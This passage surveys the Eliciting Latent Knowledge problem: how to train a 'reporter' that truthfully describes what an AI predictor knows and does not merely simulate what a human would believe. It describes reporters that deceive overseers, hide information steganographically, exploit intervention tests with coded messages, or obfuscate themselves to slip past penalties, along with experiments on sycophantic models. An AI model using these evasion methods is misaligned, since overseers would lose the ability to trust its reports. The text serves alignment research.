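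The authors worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower. The predictor's beliefs about the world might be tangled up with its rules of thumb for thinking, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy among them. If the predictor reasons about atoms, people know what a correct translation would look like, because they know that diamonds are made of atoms. There may be no similar explanation of how a messy model's concepts relate to human ones, or none short enough to use. It is then hard to tell whether a reporter is describing what the model represents or just predicting what a person would say.

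Christiano and colleagues based this worry on the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some of the computation but not a lot of it. They thought models might become harder to understand as they overtook people. They also found it plausible that models think mostly in human concepts, and they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK. (The other main difficulty they had in mind was a predictor that runs learning processes of its own.)

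Later work supports both sides. *Natural Latents* (2025) lists signs that different minds settle on similar concepts: people can communicate, today's networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and researchers can often graft parts of one network onto another. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) goes further. It cites work finding that large models represent human concepts linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of activations can recover them. It then assumes that for a very capable model, a linear translation into human concepts is exact.

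*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that machines have some concepts that people lack, and that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection. It also warns that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks because those are what they look for.

The signs of convergence make a total mismatch look less likely. They are weaker evidence about whether a particular concept matches ours in an unusual case. For example, a model's idea of "the diamond is safe" might no longer match ours after a kind of tampering that nobody has imagined. Finding many familiar concepts in a network also doesn't show how much of its computation uses unfamiliar ones. *Natural Latents* treats convergence as a starting point and asks what properties an AI's concepts would need to guarantee faithful translation.

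### Extrapolating to a better judge

Developers may not need labels that are right about the hardest cases. They could collect judgments of increasing quality, teach a model how the judgments improve, and ask it for the judgment of someone better still. Let $H(1)$ be a hasty judge, $H(2)$ a more careful one, and so on up to $H(N)$, the best judge available. The hope is that a model trained on all of their judgments will extrapolate to the truth, or at least to $H(K)$ for some very large $K$.

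An early attempt to collect this kind of data shows that even the first step is awkward. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict people's slow judgments from many fast ones and a smaller number of slow ones. They asked people to estimate the probability that a statement was true. For statements comparing quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, people answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise, and then another 180. For statements by politicians, they had more time and could search the web.

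More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had expected, and they concluded that their data was unlikely to be a good test. Their task was also easier than the one ELK requires, because they had real slow judgments to train on and check against, while nobody has judgments from $H(K)$.

The Alignment Research Center objected to this approach in 2022 because training might produce a simulator of some judge $H(M)$ who is better than $H(N)$ but still fallible. If simulating that judge is simpler and faster than direct translation, nothing in training favours the translator. The simulator would not report any tampering that $H(M)$ would overlook.

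Developers could respond by tagging every judgment with its number $n$. To do well, the model would then have to reproduce each judge's characteristic mistakes, which no single $H(M)$ does. It would have to learn how $H(n)$ changes with $n$, and developers could then ask for a very large $n$. ARC replies that the simplest way to learn this is probably to model the process that produced the data. Such a model may behave badly when given an $n$ that the process could never have produced.

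In an invented example, judges come in five grades, and a judge of grade $n$ notices tricks up to difficulty $n$. One reporter learns to report tricks up to difficulty $n$. Another learns to predict what the developers' staff wrote on clips with the tag $n$. They give identical answers for tags 1 to 5. When the tag is 50, the first reporter reports far subtler tricks than any judge could notice. The second gives the same answer as for tag 5, because no judge ever had the tag 50 and it is most likely a typo for 5.

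### Training with a description of the judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to the tagging idea on real language models. During training, each prompt describes whoever is judging the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any used in training. Harris and colleagues argue that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving feedback without flaws, which seems right for known faults such as a judge's political bias.

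Their first experiment used biased political writing. They made 3,240 pairs of prompts for opposite sides of the same issue, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the answers under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on these answers: one without labels, one with the correct profile in each prompt, and a control with the profiles shuffled at random. At test time, the prompt described an "unbiased" evaluator, which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides evenly on 1,350 new pairs.

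The second experiment concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, saw a sum of two one-digit numbers with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on how suggestible the imaginary judge was, measured by a number $s$:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
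| User's answer is right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt expressed as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%. Each version had nine training runs that differed only in their random starting points.

| | Even-handed answers | Wrong agreement with the user | Accuracy on sums |
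|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the shuffled control rules out the possibility that any extra text in the prompt would have done the same. The effect on sums was unreliable, though. Six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the label, while the other three remained sycophantic. (The wrong agreements appear to be a share of all the answers, only half of which concerned wrong sums. On that reading, the original model agreed with users nearly every time.)

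In the political experiment, training on slanted articles damaged the model's ability to be even-handed when instructed to be unbiased, and the labels preserved only some of that ability. Given the same instruction, the original model was more even-handed than any trained version, although it also refused more often. Harris and colleagues caution that related Claude models wrote the training articles and graded the results, which may have inflated the gains.

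Neither experiment tests ARC's objection very hard. An unbiased evaluator lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so a model could do fairly well by aiming for the middle of its training data. In the experiment with sums, as the table of rewards shows, honesty already earns a higher reward whenever $s$ is below 1, which was true for half of the training range. A model that learned "be honest when the suggestibility is below 67%" would behave perfectly at 0%, even though that label was new.

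Harris and colleagues discuss almost the same objection, that a model might use the label only to look up real evaluators it has encountered, and so ignore a description of one who doesn't exist. They expect models to rely at least partly on the label's literal meaning, because it gives information about the judge that the model would otherwise lack. They say they are uncertain, and they aim to improve alignment, not to solve it in the worst case.

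Testing ARC's objection would require a case where every judge in training misses something that the model knows. For example, researchers could plant faults in code that even their best reviewers overlook, check separately that the model can detect them, and train it on the reviewers' labelled verdicts. They could then ask the model for the verdict of a reviewer who misses nothing. A model that had learned to simulate reviewers might still approve the faulty code.

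## Penalising how the reporter computes its answers

After every improvement to the labels, some human simulator could still match them all, usually by simulating a better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues therefore also look for differences in how the human simulator and the direct translator work. If the simulator has to be larger or slower, developers can penalise size or running time, and the simulator's penalty will be larger.

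With a regulariser, training minimises the sum

$$J(R)=L(R)+\lambda\,C(R)$$

where $L(R)$ is the reporter's average loss on the labelled questions, $C(R)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The pseudocode in the ELK report uses $\lambda=0.1$. If both reporters match every label, $L$ is zero for both, and any positive $\lambda$ favours the one with the smaller penalty. When some labels are wrong, the size of $\lambda$ matters. In the example with the cut glass, the translator's loss was 0.01 higher than the simulator's. With $\lambda=0.1$, the translator wins only if its penalty is more than 0.1 below the simulator's.

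Such a penalty gets around the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, but it helps only if the translator really is the cheaper reporter.

### Complexity

A human simulator contains a model of how people see the world, including how their concepts relate to one another. The direct translator needs a function for each human concept, but it doesn't need to model how the concepts interact. This suggests penalising the reporter's complexity, for example by adding the sum of its squared weights to the training loss, or by stopping training before it can learn anything elaborate.

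Developers could go further and train a reporter to answer only one question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator would then need only a few entries in its dictionary, while the simulator would still need the whole human model. If the reporter's answers to that question were trustworthy, developers could use them to help with other questions by training a general reporter that is required to agree with them.

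The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator may have to keep growing. For example, to report how many people are in a room, the translator has to connect the predictor's nodes to the concept of a person. Each move from representing rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields adds a layer between the nodes and that concept, so the function connecting them gets longer.

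Christiano and colleagues call this example unrealistic and note that it couldn't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists a similar combination among the features that make ELK hard: a severe ontology mismatch, which makes translation complex, and a human model simpler than the predictor's.

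The Game of Life gives a more precise version. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, with simple rules that determine a cell's next state from its neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that covers five cells and moves diagonally.

To report whether an object is present, the translator has to store the object's exact pattern and compare it with the grid cell by cell, so its complexity and running time grow in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues argue that its complexity and running time grow more slowly, so it is both simpler and faster than the translator when the patterns are large enough.

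The figures in the following table are invented, but they follow the same pattern. The translator uses one unit for every ten nodes in the predictor. The simulator uses 20,000 units for the human model, plus ten times the square root of the number of nodes in the predictor. A unit could be a parameter or a step of computation.

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheaper reporter |
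|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | Translator |
| 250,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | Simulator |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 120,000 | Simulator |

Below 250,000 nodes, the penalty works as intended. Above that, it favours the human simulator and is worse than no penalty. If running the predictor takes one unit of computation per node, the translator still adds only a tenth to that total, but the simulator adds even less.

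Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest tried to avoid this reversal by growing the predictor in small steps. Developers would train a series of predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. The first predictor would be small enough for translation to be easier than simulation. After that, updating the translator should incur a smaller penalty than switching to a simulator.

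ARC replies that a predictor may later add a second, very different way of predicting. The translator must then learn to translate the new method from scratch, even if that method has little influence on the forecasts at first. Adding a human simulator for the new method alone could incur a smaller penalty. The resulting reporter would translate some of what the predictor knows and simulate a person for the rest.

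### Computation time

The human simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one simple question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Developers could exploit this difference by penalising or limiting the reporter's running time.

The table leaves out how hard the questions are, so it doesn't settle whether this penalty fails too. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, answering almost any question might mean reading a great many of them. But the simulator that the better labels failed to rule out does the best inference it can, which could take a lot of computation on a hard question. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, and this saving may grow along with the predictor.

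Suppose the training questions for the predictor with a million nodes require inference that the predictor has already done but that would take the simulator another 200,000 units. The simulator now needs 230,000 units and the translator still needs 100,000, so the translator again has the lower penalty.

The counterexample is a training set without such questions. If inference in the human model were always easy, the simulator would need a fixed amount of computation, and with a large enough predictor, translation would again need more. Some inference is hard, such as working out what an encrypted message says, but a question about the message doesn't help the translator if the predictor can't decrypt it either.

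Developers therefore need correctly labelled questions that are hard to answer by human inference but that the predictor has already solved. Translation must also save more time than other ways of speeding up the simulator, or training might find one of those instead.

Christiano and colleagues found this case much more hopeful than the earlier ones. With the complexity penalty, the breaker can imagine a larger predictor and the builder has no obvious answer, but with the time penalty the outcome also depends on the training questions, which developers choose. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they thought consistency checks might provide some of the difficulty needed.

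They would also accept a reporter that is not fully honest. Suppose the penalties favour a reporter that uses direct translation as one step but also takes shortcuts that occasionally make it answer wrongly. Training would then have found a translator, which they consider the hardest part of the problem. Developers could try to recover the translator through imitative generalisation. People would search for information that helps them do well at the same penalised task. That information should include both the translator and the shortcuts, and people would then use only the translator to answer questions. The authors thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator.

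### Reading late variables

The predictor computes its forecast video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the translator needs only the facts that the predictor worked out on the way to it. A reporter that relies on the final, most "downstream" variables is therefore suspicious. Christiano and colleagues propose charging the reporter for the work behind everything it reads:

$$C(R)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[T_{\text{pred}}(A_i)+T_{\text{rep}}(q_i)\right]$$

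Here $A_i$ is the set of activations that the reporter reads to answer question $q_i$, $T_{\text{pred}}(A_i)$ is the computation the predictor needs to produce them, and $T_{\text{rep}}(q_i)$ is the reporter's own computation. Without the $T_{\text{rep}}$ term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the predictor's computation without being penalised.

Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves. The screen may rip long afterwards. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator has to compute the rest of the forecast, because what a viewer believes depends on whether the screen rips before the video ends.

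This argument fails if the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. Consider a robber who works in this order:

1. The robber fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place.
2. Later, the robber decides whether to steal it, and goes ahead only if nobody will be able to tell.

After the first step, the predictor has computed that nobody watching will think the diamond was stolen, but not whether it will be. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds good evidence that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe that it is. It would answer after the first step, while the translator would also have to run the second step.

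People's beliefs are correct on the training clips, so this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy there. If it saves time on even a few clips, training may favour it. The danger is greater when the vault's own search chooses the plans. Rigging the camera early may be the only kind of tampering that this reporter reports as safe, and the search would then favour plans that do that.

### Limiting what the reporter can read

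Several contest entries restricted the reporter's access to the predictor instead of penalising computation. One version lets the reporter choose which activations to read for each question, and penalises it according to how many it reads. Another adds a "reconstructor", a separate model that tries to rebuild the video from the same activations, and penalises the reporter when the reconstructor succeeds. The Alignment Research Center objects to both with a version of the robber's story, arguing that a smaller or less revealing set of activations is sometimes enough to work out what people will believe but not what is true.

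Developers could instead choose in advance a small set of activations that the reporter can read for each question. In the Game of Life, for example, a question about one place at one time might need only the cells nearby. But a predictor may not store facts in predictable places. It might keep a running list of claims in an internal language, where the position of "the diamond has gone" would depend on which claims were added before it. A reporter limited to a fixed set of activations might then be unable to answer most questions, and letting it search the list would bring back the problem with adaptive choice.

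Another option is to give many reporters different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. The Alignment Research Center replies that simulation may need far fewer activations than translation, in which case nearly every subset large enough for translation would also allow simulation.

An invented calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose translation needs 10,000 particular activations, simulation needs ten others, and each activation stays in a subset with probability $p$. The chance that a subset allows only translation is

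$$p^{10{,}000}\,(1-p^{10})$$

Even with the best choice of $p$, this is only about 1 in 2,700. A very large collection of reporters might still include a few such subsets. But in practice, information about the video may be spread over many activations, in which case the simulator could work without any particular ten of them.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Another proposal puts a further model, the compressor, between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor turns the predictor's state into a shorter code, and the reporter must answer a large set of questions from that code. Developers train the compressor either to make the code as short as possible or to prevent a reconstructor model from rebuilding the video from it. Without the video, it should be harder for the reporter to compute what a viewer would believe.

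But the compressor still has access to everything. It could simulate the viewer, work out their answers to all the questions, and put only those answers in the code. With 20 yes-or-no questions, 20 bits would be enough. Nobody could rebuild the video from the code, and the reporter would only have to read out the viewer's answers, including the mistakes. The code could even be shorter than one that allows translation, because it would contain only what is meaningful to people.

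The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was less confident in this counterexample. The most direct way to find the best code is to go through every possible world, which would take far too long. Faster approximations exist in some settings, but it is more pessimistic to assume that one is always available. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

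Other entrants wanted to detect the simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. For example, developers could penalise a reporter if a small change to its weights turned it into a good predictor of what people do. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce an obfuscated simulator, whose workings are so scrambled that nobody can easily adapt it to another task. If simulation takes much less computation than translation, even an obfuscated simulator could take less than a translator.

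### Using several penalties together

If Christiano and colleagues had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter would most likely give the answer a person would give, so an alarm that no human viewer would have raised is probably correct, even if all the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

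For each kind of tampering, the collection needs only one reporter that detects it, so a penalty can be useful even if it often fails. The authors at first thought the core of ELK was to find any loss that favours the translator over the human simulator. Several of their penalties do this in the simplest cases. The time penalty, for example, favours the simulator only when the predictor takes a lot of computation to translate and the training questions are easy to answer by human inference. The penalties therefore reduce the range of cases in which training favours the simulator, although we can't tell from theoretical arguments how many real networks still fall in that range.

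## Testing the reporter's answers against something else

Besides penalizing the reporter's size and running time, developers can test its answers by comparing them across inputs, trying the reporter on other predictors, or giving the answers to a second AI that has to use them. Such a test separates the direct translator from the human simulator only if the simulator does worse on it.

Many such tests come from the contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in January and February 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A training strategy qualified for a prize if it survived every counterexample that ARC had described so far, even if ARC could break it by assuming something new about the predictor or the humans. The prizes are therefore a rough guide to how much ARC had to assume,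 although ARC admits that it made many fuzzy judgment calls. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which was reserved for ideas that ARC had not considered and that looked especially promising or took a new idea to break.

### Trying the reporter on other predictors

A direct translator interprets the internal nodes of one particular predictor. It might report a diamond whenever the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, a rule that would be meaningless for a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that stores those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with.

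Counting predictors is impractical, so their pseudocode searches for the simplest one that fits the reporter. Let $|R|$ be the complexity of the reporter, $|P|$ that of the real predictor, and $|P_R|$ that of the simplest predictor with which the reporter's answers look plausible. Leaving out the small terms for implausible answers, the penalty is

$$C(R)=|R|+|P|-|P_R|$$

In an invented example, $|P|$ is 100. The translator has a complexity of 40, and it reveals so much about the predictor that the simplest predictor consistent with it has a complexity of 70. The translator's penalty is therefore $40+100-70=70$. The simulator has a complexity of 15, but a predictor of complexity 20 is consistent with it, so the simulator's penalty is $15+100-20=95$.

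A bad reporter could instead memorise the predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check and outputs nonsense if the predictor doesn't match the memorised one. Otherwise, it simulates a person to answer the question. This reporter works with only one predictor, so the last two terms cancel and its penalty is just its own complexity. In the example, that is 15 for the simulator plus 100 for the memorised predictor, which is still more than the translator's penalty.

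The penalty fails when the predictor is simple to describe. If $|P|$ is 10, then $|P_R|$ cannot be more than 10, and the translator's penalty is at least 40, which is higher than the memorising reporter's penalty of 25. A predictor can have a short description and still be enormous, for example when it applies a few laws of physics to a vast number of atoms.

This is enough to make the penalty fail in the worst case, though only with an unusual predictor. Any good predictor of the vault also has to know about people, and that knowledge takes a lot of description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the simulator captures what the predictor knows about people just as well as the translator does, but they say the question isn't completely settled. They see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they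 think is typical.

They also suggest a way to shorten the translator when the predictor is simple. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and a search could then find whatever in the predictor fits those facts. But the search might return the human simulator, whose answers fit them too. Developers would need a simple restriction that excludes it, and it isn't clear that one exists.

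### Comparing answers across inputs

A human simulator considers each input separately and gives the answer a person would find convincing, so its answers can form odd patterns across inputs. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but the tampering is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that plan, people may suspect that it reports only what a viewer could detect.

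Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler pattern. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with its sensors, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of these plans have a harmless-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X helps to corrupt the camera. Given X, it predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 50% chance that the diamond looks safe. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so their estimates would still be 1% and 2%.

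The simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so half of them show the diamond in place. It explains each video as a person would, and a person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Either one is enough to explain the video, so the simulator rarely reports both.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
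| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, as reported | 0.5% | under 1% |

Developers could penalise the gap between the last two rows. Real events are rarely independent. For example, a vault might have the resources for only one of these actions. Even so, the simulator would show the stronger negative correlation.

A more elaborate simulator could remove the pattern by starting with the answers a person would give, looking for correlations that would reveal it as a simulator, and adjusting its answers to hide them. It might even look more consistent than the direct translator, because human expectations contain errors that honest answers would expose.

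But if developers choose the comparisons at random, a bad reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an exponentially large number of situations, and answering honestly might be the way to do that with the least computation. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the result in complexity theory that a weak checker can verify far more claims by questioning two powerful provers that can't communicate than by questioning one.

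Their argument against the penalty has two steps. First, they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. Second, they suspect that cheating could be fast, because most of the computation depends on the human model, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. The exception is finding out in which direction people's expectations are wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the predictor many times. They imagine that the reporter could instead use an intermediate model, perhaps twice the size of the human model when the predictor is a trillion times larger. This model would find many of the same human errors with very little computation.

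The authors call this argument "very far from watertight". They only sketch the cheating procedure, and they say that evaluating it properly would require writing out both the procedure and the checks and confirming that the cheat gets a low loss. The shortcut also needs a suitable intermediate model to exist. So a consistency check that favours honesty may exist, but nobody has found one or ruled it out.

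### Answers that a second AI can use

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state because the translator, unlike the simulator, distinguishes between futures that look the same on video. But a simulator can use that state as a random seed to choose among the stories a viewer would find believable, so its answers vary without giving any information about the diamond. ARC already had this counterexample, so the best of these entries received only honourable mentions.

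By far the most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should be easy for a weak second AI to use, but it would have trouble working backwards from randomly chosen stories.

Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar build this test into the predictor. One part of their network represents the situation, and the part that forecasts the video can learn about that representation only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. Training rewards good forecasts, and separate training on human-labelled questions keeps the language natural. Suppose the vault has put up a screen that will later rip. The forecaster can predict the rip if it asks an honest reporter about the screen, but its forecast is worse if the reporter says only what a person would have realised.

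The authors list two ways around the bottleneck. The forecaster might ask "what was the input" and do all the work itself, or the reporter might hide information in its answers. They suggest penalising long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that don't look human. These penalties might make the forecasts less accurate, which would give developers a reason to use an unsafe system instead.

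Hiding information inside an innocent-looking message is called steganography. For example, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the pedestal still has the diamond on it" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit. A reporter can also answer arbitrarily when people don't know the truth. This may carry more information than honesty does. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability $p$ carries on average

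$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If the honest answer is "yes" 1% of the time, that is about 0.08 bits, while a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries a full bit.

The Alignment Research Center thinks a reporter can essentially always do this, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed this way. It gave prizes to entries with some defence, such as limiting reporters to a few possible answers or requiring their answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter can get past these defences only if it can efficiently encode a message in its choice of a complete, believable story about the world.

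Events on the dark side of the moon would give the reporter plenty of freedom, though developers could avoid asking about them. Where tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts uncertain, including whether any tampering took place. ARC calls this counterexample a substantive additional assumption, because finding such stories may take too much computation. One of the proposal's authors agrees in a comment on it that simple measures such as an entropy penalty don't solve the general problem.

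### Private codes in real networks

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since trained networks on something close to the most popular version of this idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train a "verbaliser" to describe a language model's activation in words and a "reconstructor" to recover the activation from the description. They train the two together and score them on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as the score improves.

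They don't necessarily become more truthful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested such pairs on short texts made by filling slots in a template, so that the facts were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a slot for a fact that the model had not yet read. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

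Before this training, developers usually teach both networks using written summaries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presents this step as protection against descriptions that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto's toy verbalisers also started with correct descriptions, but they still developed the codes.

A publicly released verbaliser for a 7-billion-parameter model had a different problem, which was that its score mostly reflected the gist of the text. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but when Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Many of the specific facts were missing from the activation. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction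 in Activation Explanations*, likewise found that this kind of training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details.

These results are good evidence that simple steganography can arise in ordinary training, at least in toy settings. They are weaker evidence about the prize-winning proposals, which add consistency checks or restrict the answers. In Dingeto's experiments, the codes disappeared when the model itself received extra training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. That training requires the correct facts, which developers don't have in the hard cases of ELK.

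Another entry had the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. If the reporter described the vault honestly, this helper could do useful work. But the reporter could instead describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room whose output is vital to what happens next. The helper would then run whatever calculation the predictor needed, and its picture of the vault would have almost nothing to do with the real one.

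### Requiring small changes to have small effects

Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and half as long each time after that. In the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so no viewer can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth robberies. The human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in each of the first nine robberies but safe in the tenth.

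To penalise this jump, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious choice is the distance between the predictor's activations. One version of the penalty is the average of

$$|R(q,z)-R(q,z')|\quad\text{over pairs with}\quad \lVert z-z'\rVert<\varepsilon$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the predictor's activations for two inputs, $\varepsilon$ is a small distance, and $q$ asks for something that should change gradually, such as an object's position.

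However, nearby activations may represent very different worlds. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, a small change to the activations that adds the word "not" greatly changes what they represent. The translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and a simulator's can easily be smoother. Developers could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but one may not exist. Even in ordinary physics, outcomes can change suddenly. For example, a ball that barely gets over a hill ends up far from one pushed slightly less hard.

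The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s argument requires only that the predictor represent things somewhat as language does, which is a plausible assumption. The argument defeats the versions that measure distance in this way. Some other measure might still make the translator smoother than the simulator, though ARC had not found one. Even so, ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $20,000 prize for a proposal from Marks, the largest single award in that round.

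### Changing the predictor's beliefs

Abram Demski's entry tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski treats ELK as a problem of semantics, or how to assign meaning to something. The test goes as follows:

1. A person questions the reporter about a situation and then picks an answer to change, for example from "the diamond is in the room" to "the diamond is gone".
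2. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed part.
4. The reporter answers more questions, and the person judges whether the answers make sense together.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should affect the predictor's representation of the diamond, and the consequences should follow naturally. The smallest change for a simple human simulator might affect only the predicted video, so the diamond would vanish from the picture without any cause, and later answers might not fit.

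A precise change is hard to make if each answer depends on activations scattered throughout the predictor, and the Alignment Research Center doubts that developers can avoid this in general. A bad reporter could then exploit step 2. It simulates a person as long as a certain group of activations looks normal. If those activations have been altered, it treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who believes the message. Writing this message takes a smaller change than altering what the predictor represents about the diamond, so the algorithm chooses the message, and the later answers pass every plausibility check.

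Such a reporter is contrived, but ARC's worst-case rules allow it because it does what the training rewards. It clearly defeats the version that looks for the smallest change. ARC also doubts that the other definitions of an intervention work, but explains why in less detail.

### A chain of reporters

Some entrants wanted to grow the predictor in small steps and penalise only the changes from one reporter to the next. They hoped, as many machine learning researchers do, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC objected, as it had to the complexity penalty, that the predictor may add a completely new method of prediction.

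In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks individual cells might also start to track moving objects and average the two forecasts. At first the new method might count for only 1% of the average, but translating it still takes a whole new dictionary. If the dictionary takes 100,000 units and a simulator of a person takes 20,000 (both invented figures), the smaller update is to keep translating the old method and use the simulator for the new one.

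A builder could reply that the predictor might itself need to convert between cells and objects, perhaps to simulate a crowded region in more detail. The reporter could then reuse that conversion and avoid the sudden jump. The Alignment Research Center answers that the predictor might do better to put the same resources into improving the new method until it replaces the old one. The counterexample therefore works only if translation is more complex than either method of prediction and converting between the methods is a poor use of resources. Both are possible, but neither follows from the fact that predictors sometimes change abruptly.

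### Why the answers pass

A direct translator and a human simulator can pass the same test for different reasons. For example, a test might check whether a reporter that says a diamond is in the room after ten minutes also says it is there after eleven, as people would expect. The direct translator passes because the predictor represents diamonds as staying put. In the simplest case, one neuron represents the diamond at ten minutes, another represents it at eleven, and a large weight connects them. The human simulator passes because it searches for a story that a person would believe.

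In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about using this difference. Developers would train the reporter together with an explanation of why its answers are consistent, and prefer reporters whose explanation is simple or depends on facts about the predictor. Such an explanation would be hard to produce for a bad reporter, since it would often have to involve what the training process checks for. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the idea was vague, and that they had no good account of what a "reason" is or how developers should use one.

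## Flagging outputs that arise for an unusual reason

Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to focus its approach to ELK almost entirely on finding the reasons behind good-looking outputs. Christiano described the new method in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022, which presents joint work with Mark Xu. The method does not use a reporter. Researchers take inputs for which they know the diamond stays in the vault and explain why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond. They then check whether the same explanation applies to the forecast for each new plan.

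Without a reporter, training can't produce a human simulator, and nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. But the method provides much less information than a working reporter would. It can flag that the diamond appears safe for an unusual reason, which is enough for the owner to reject a plan, but it can't identify what happened to the diamond.

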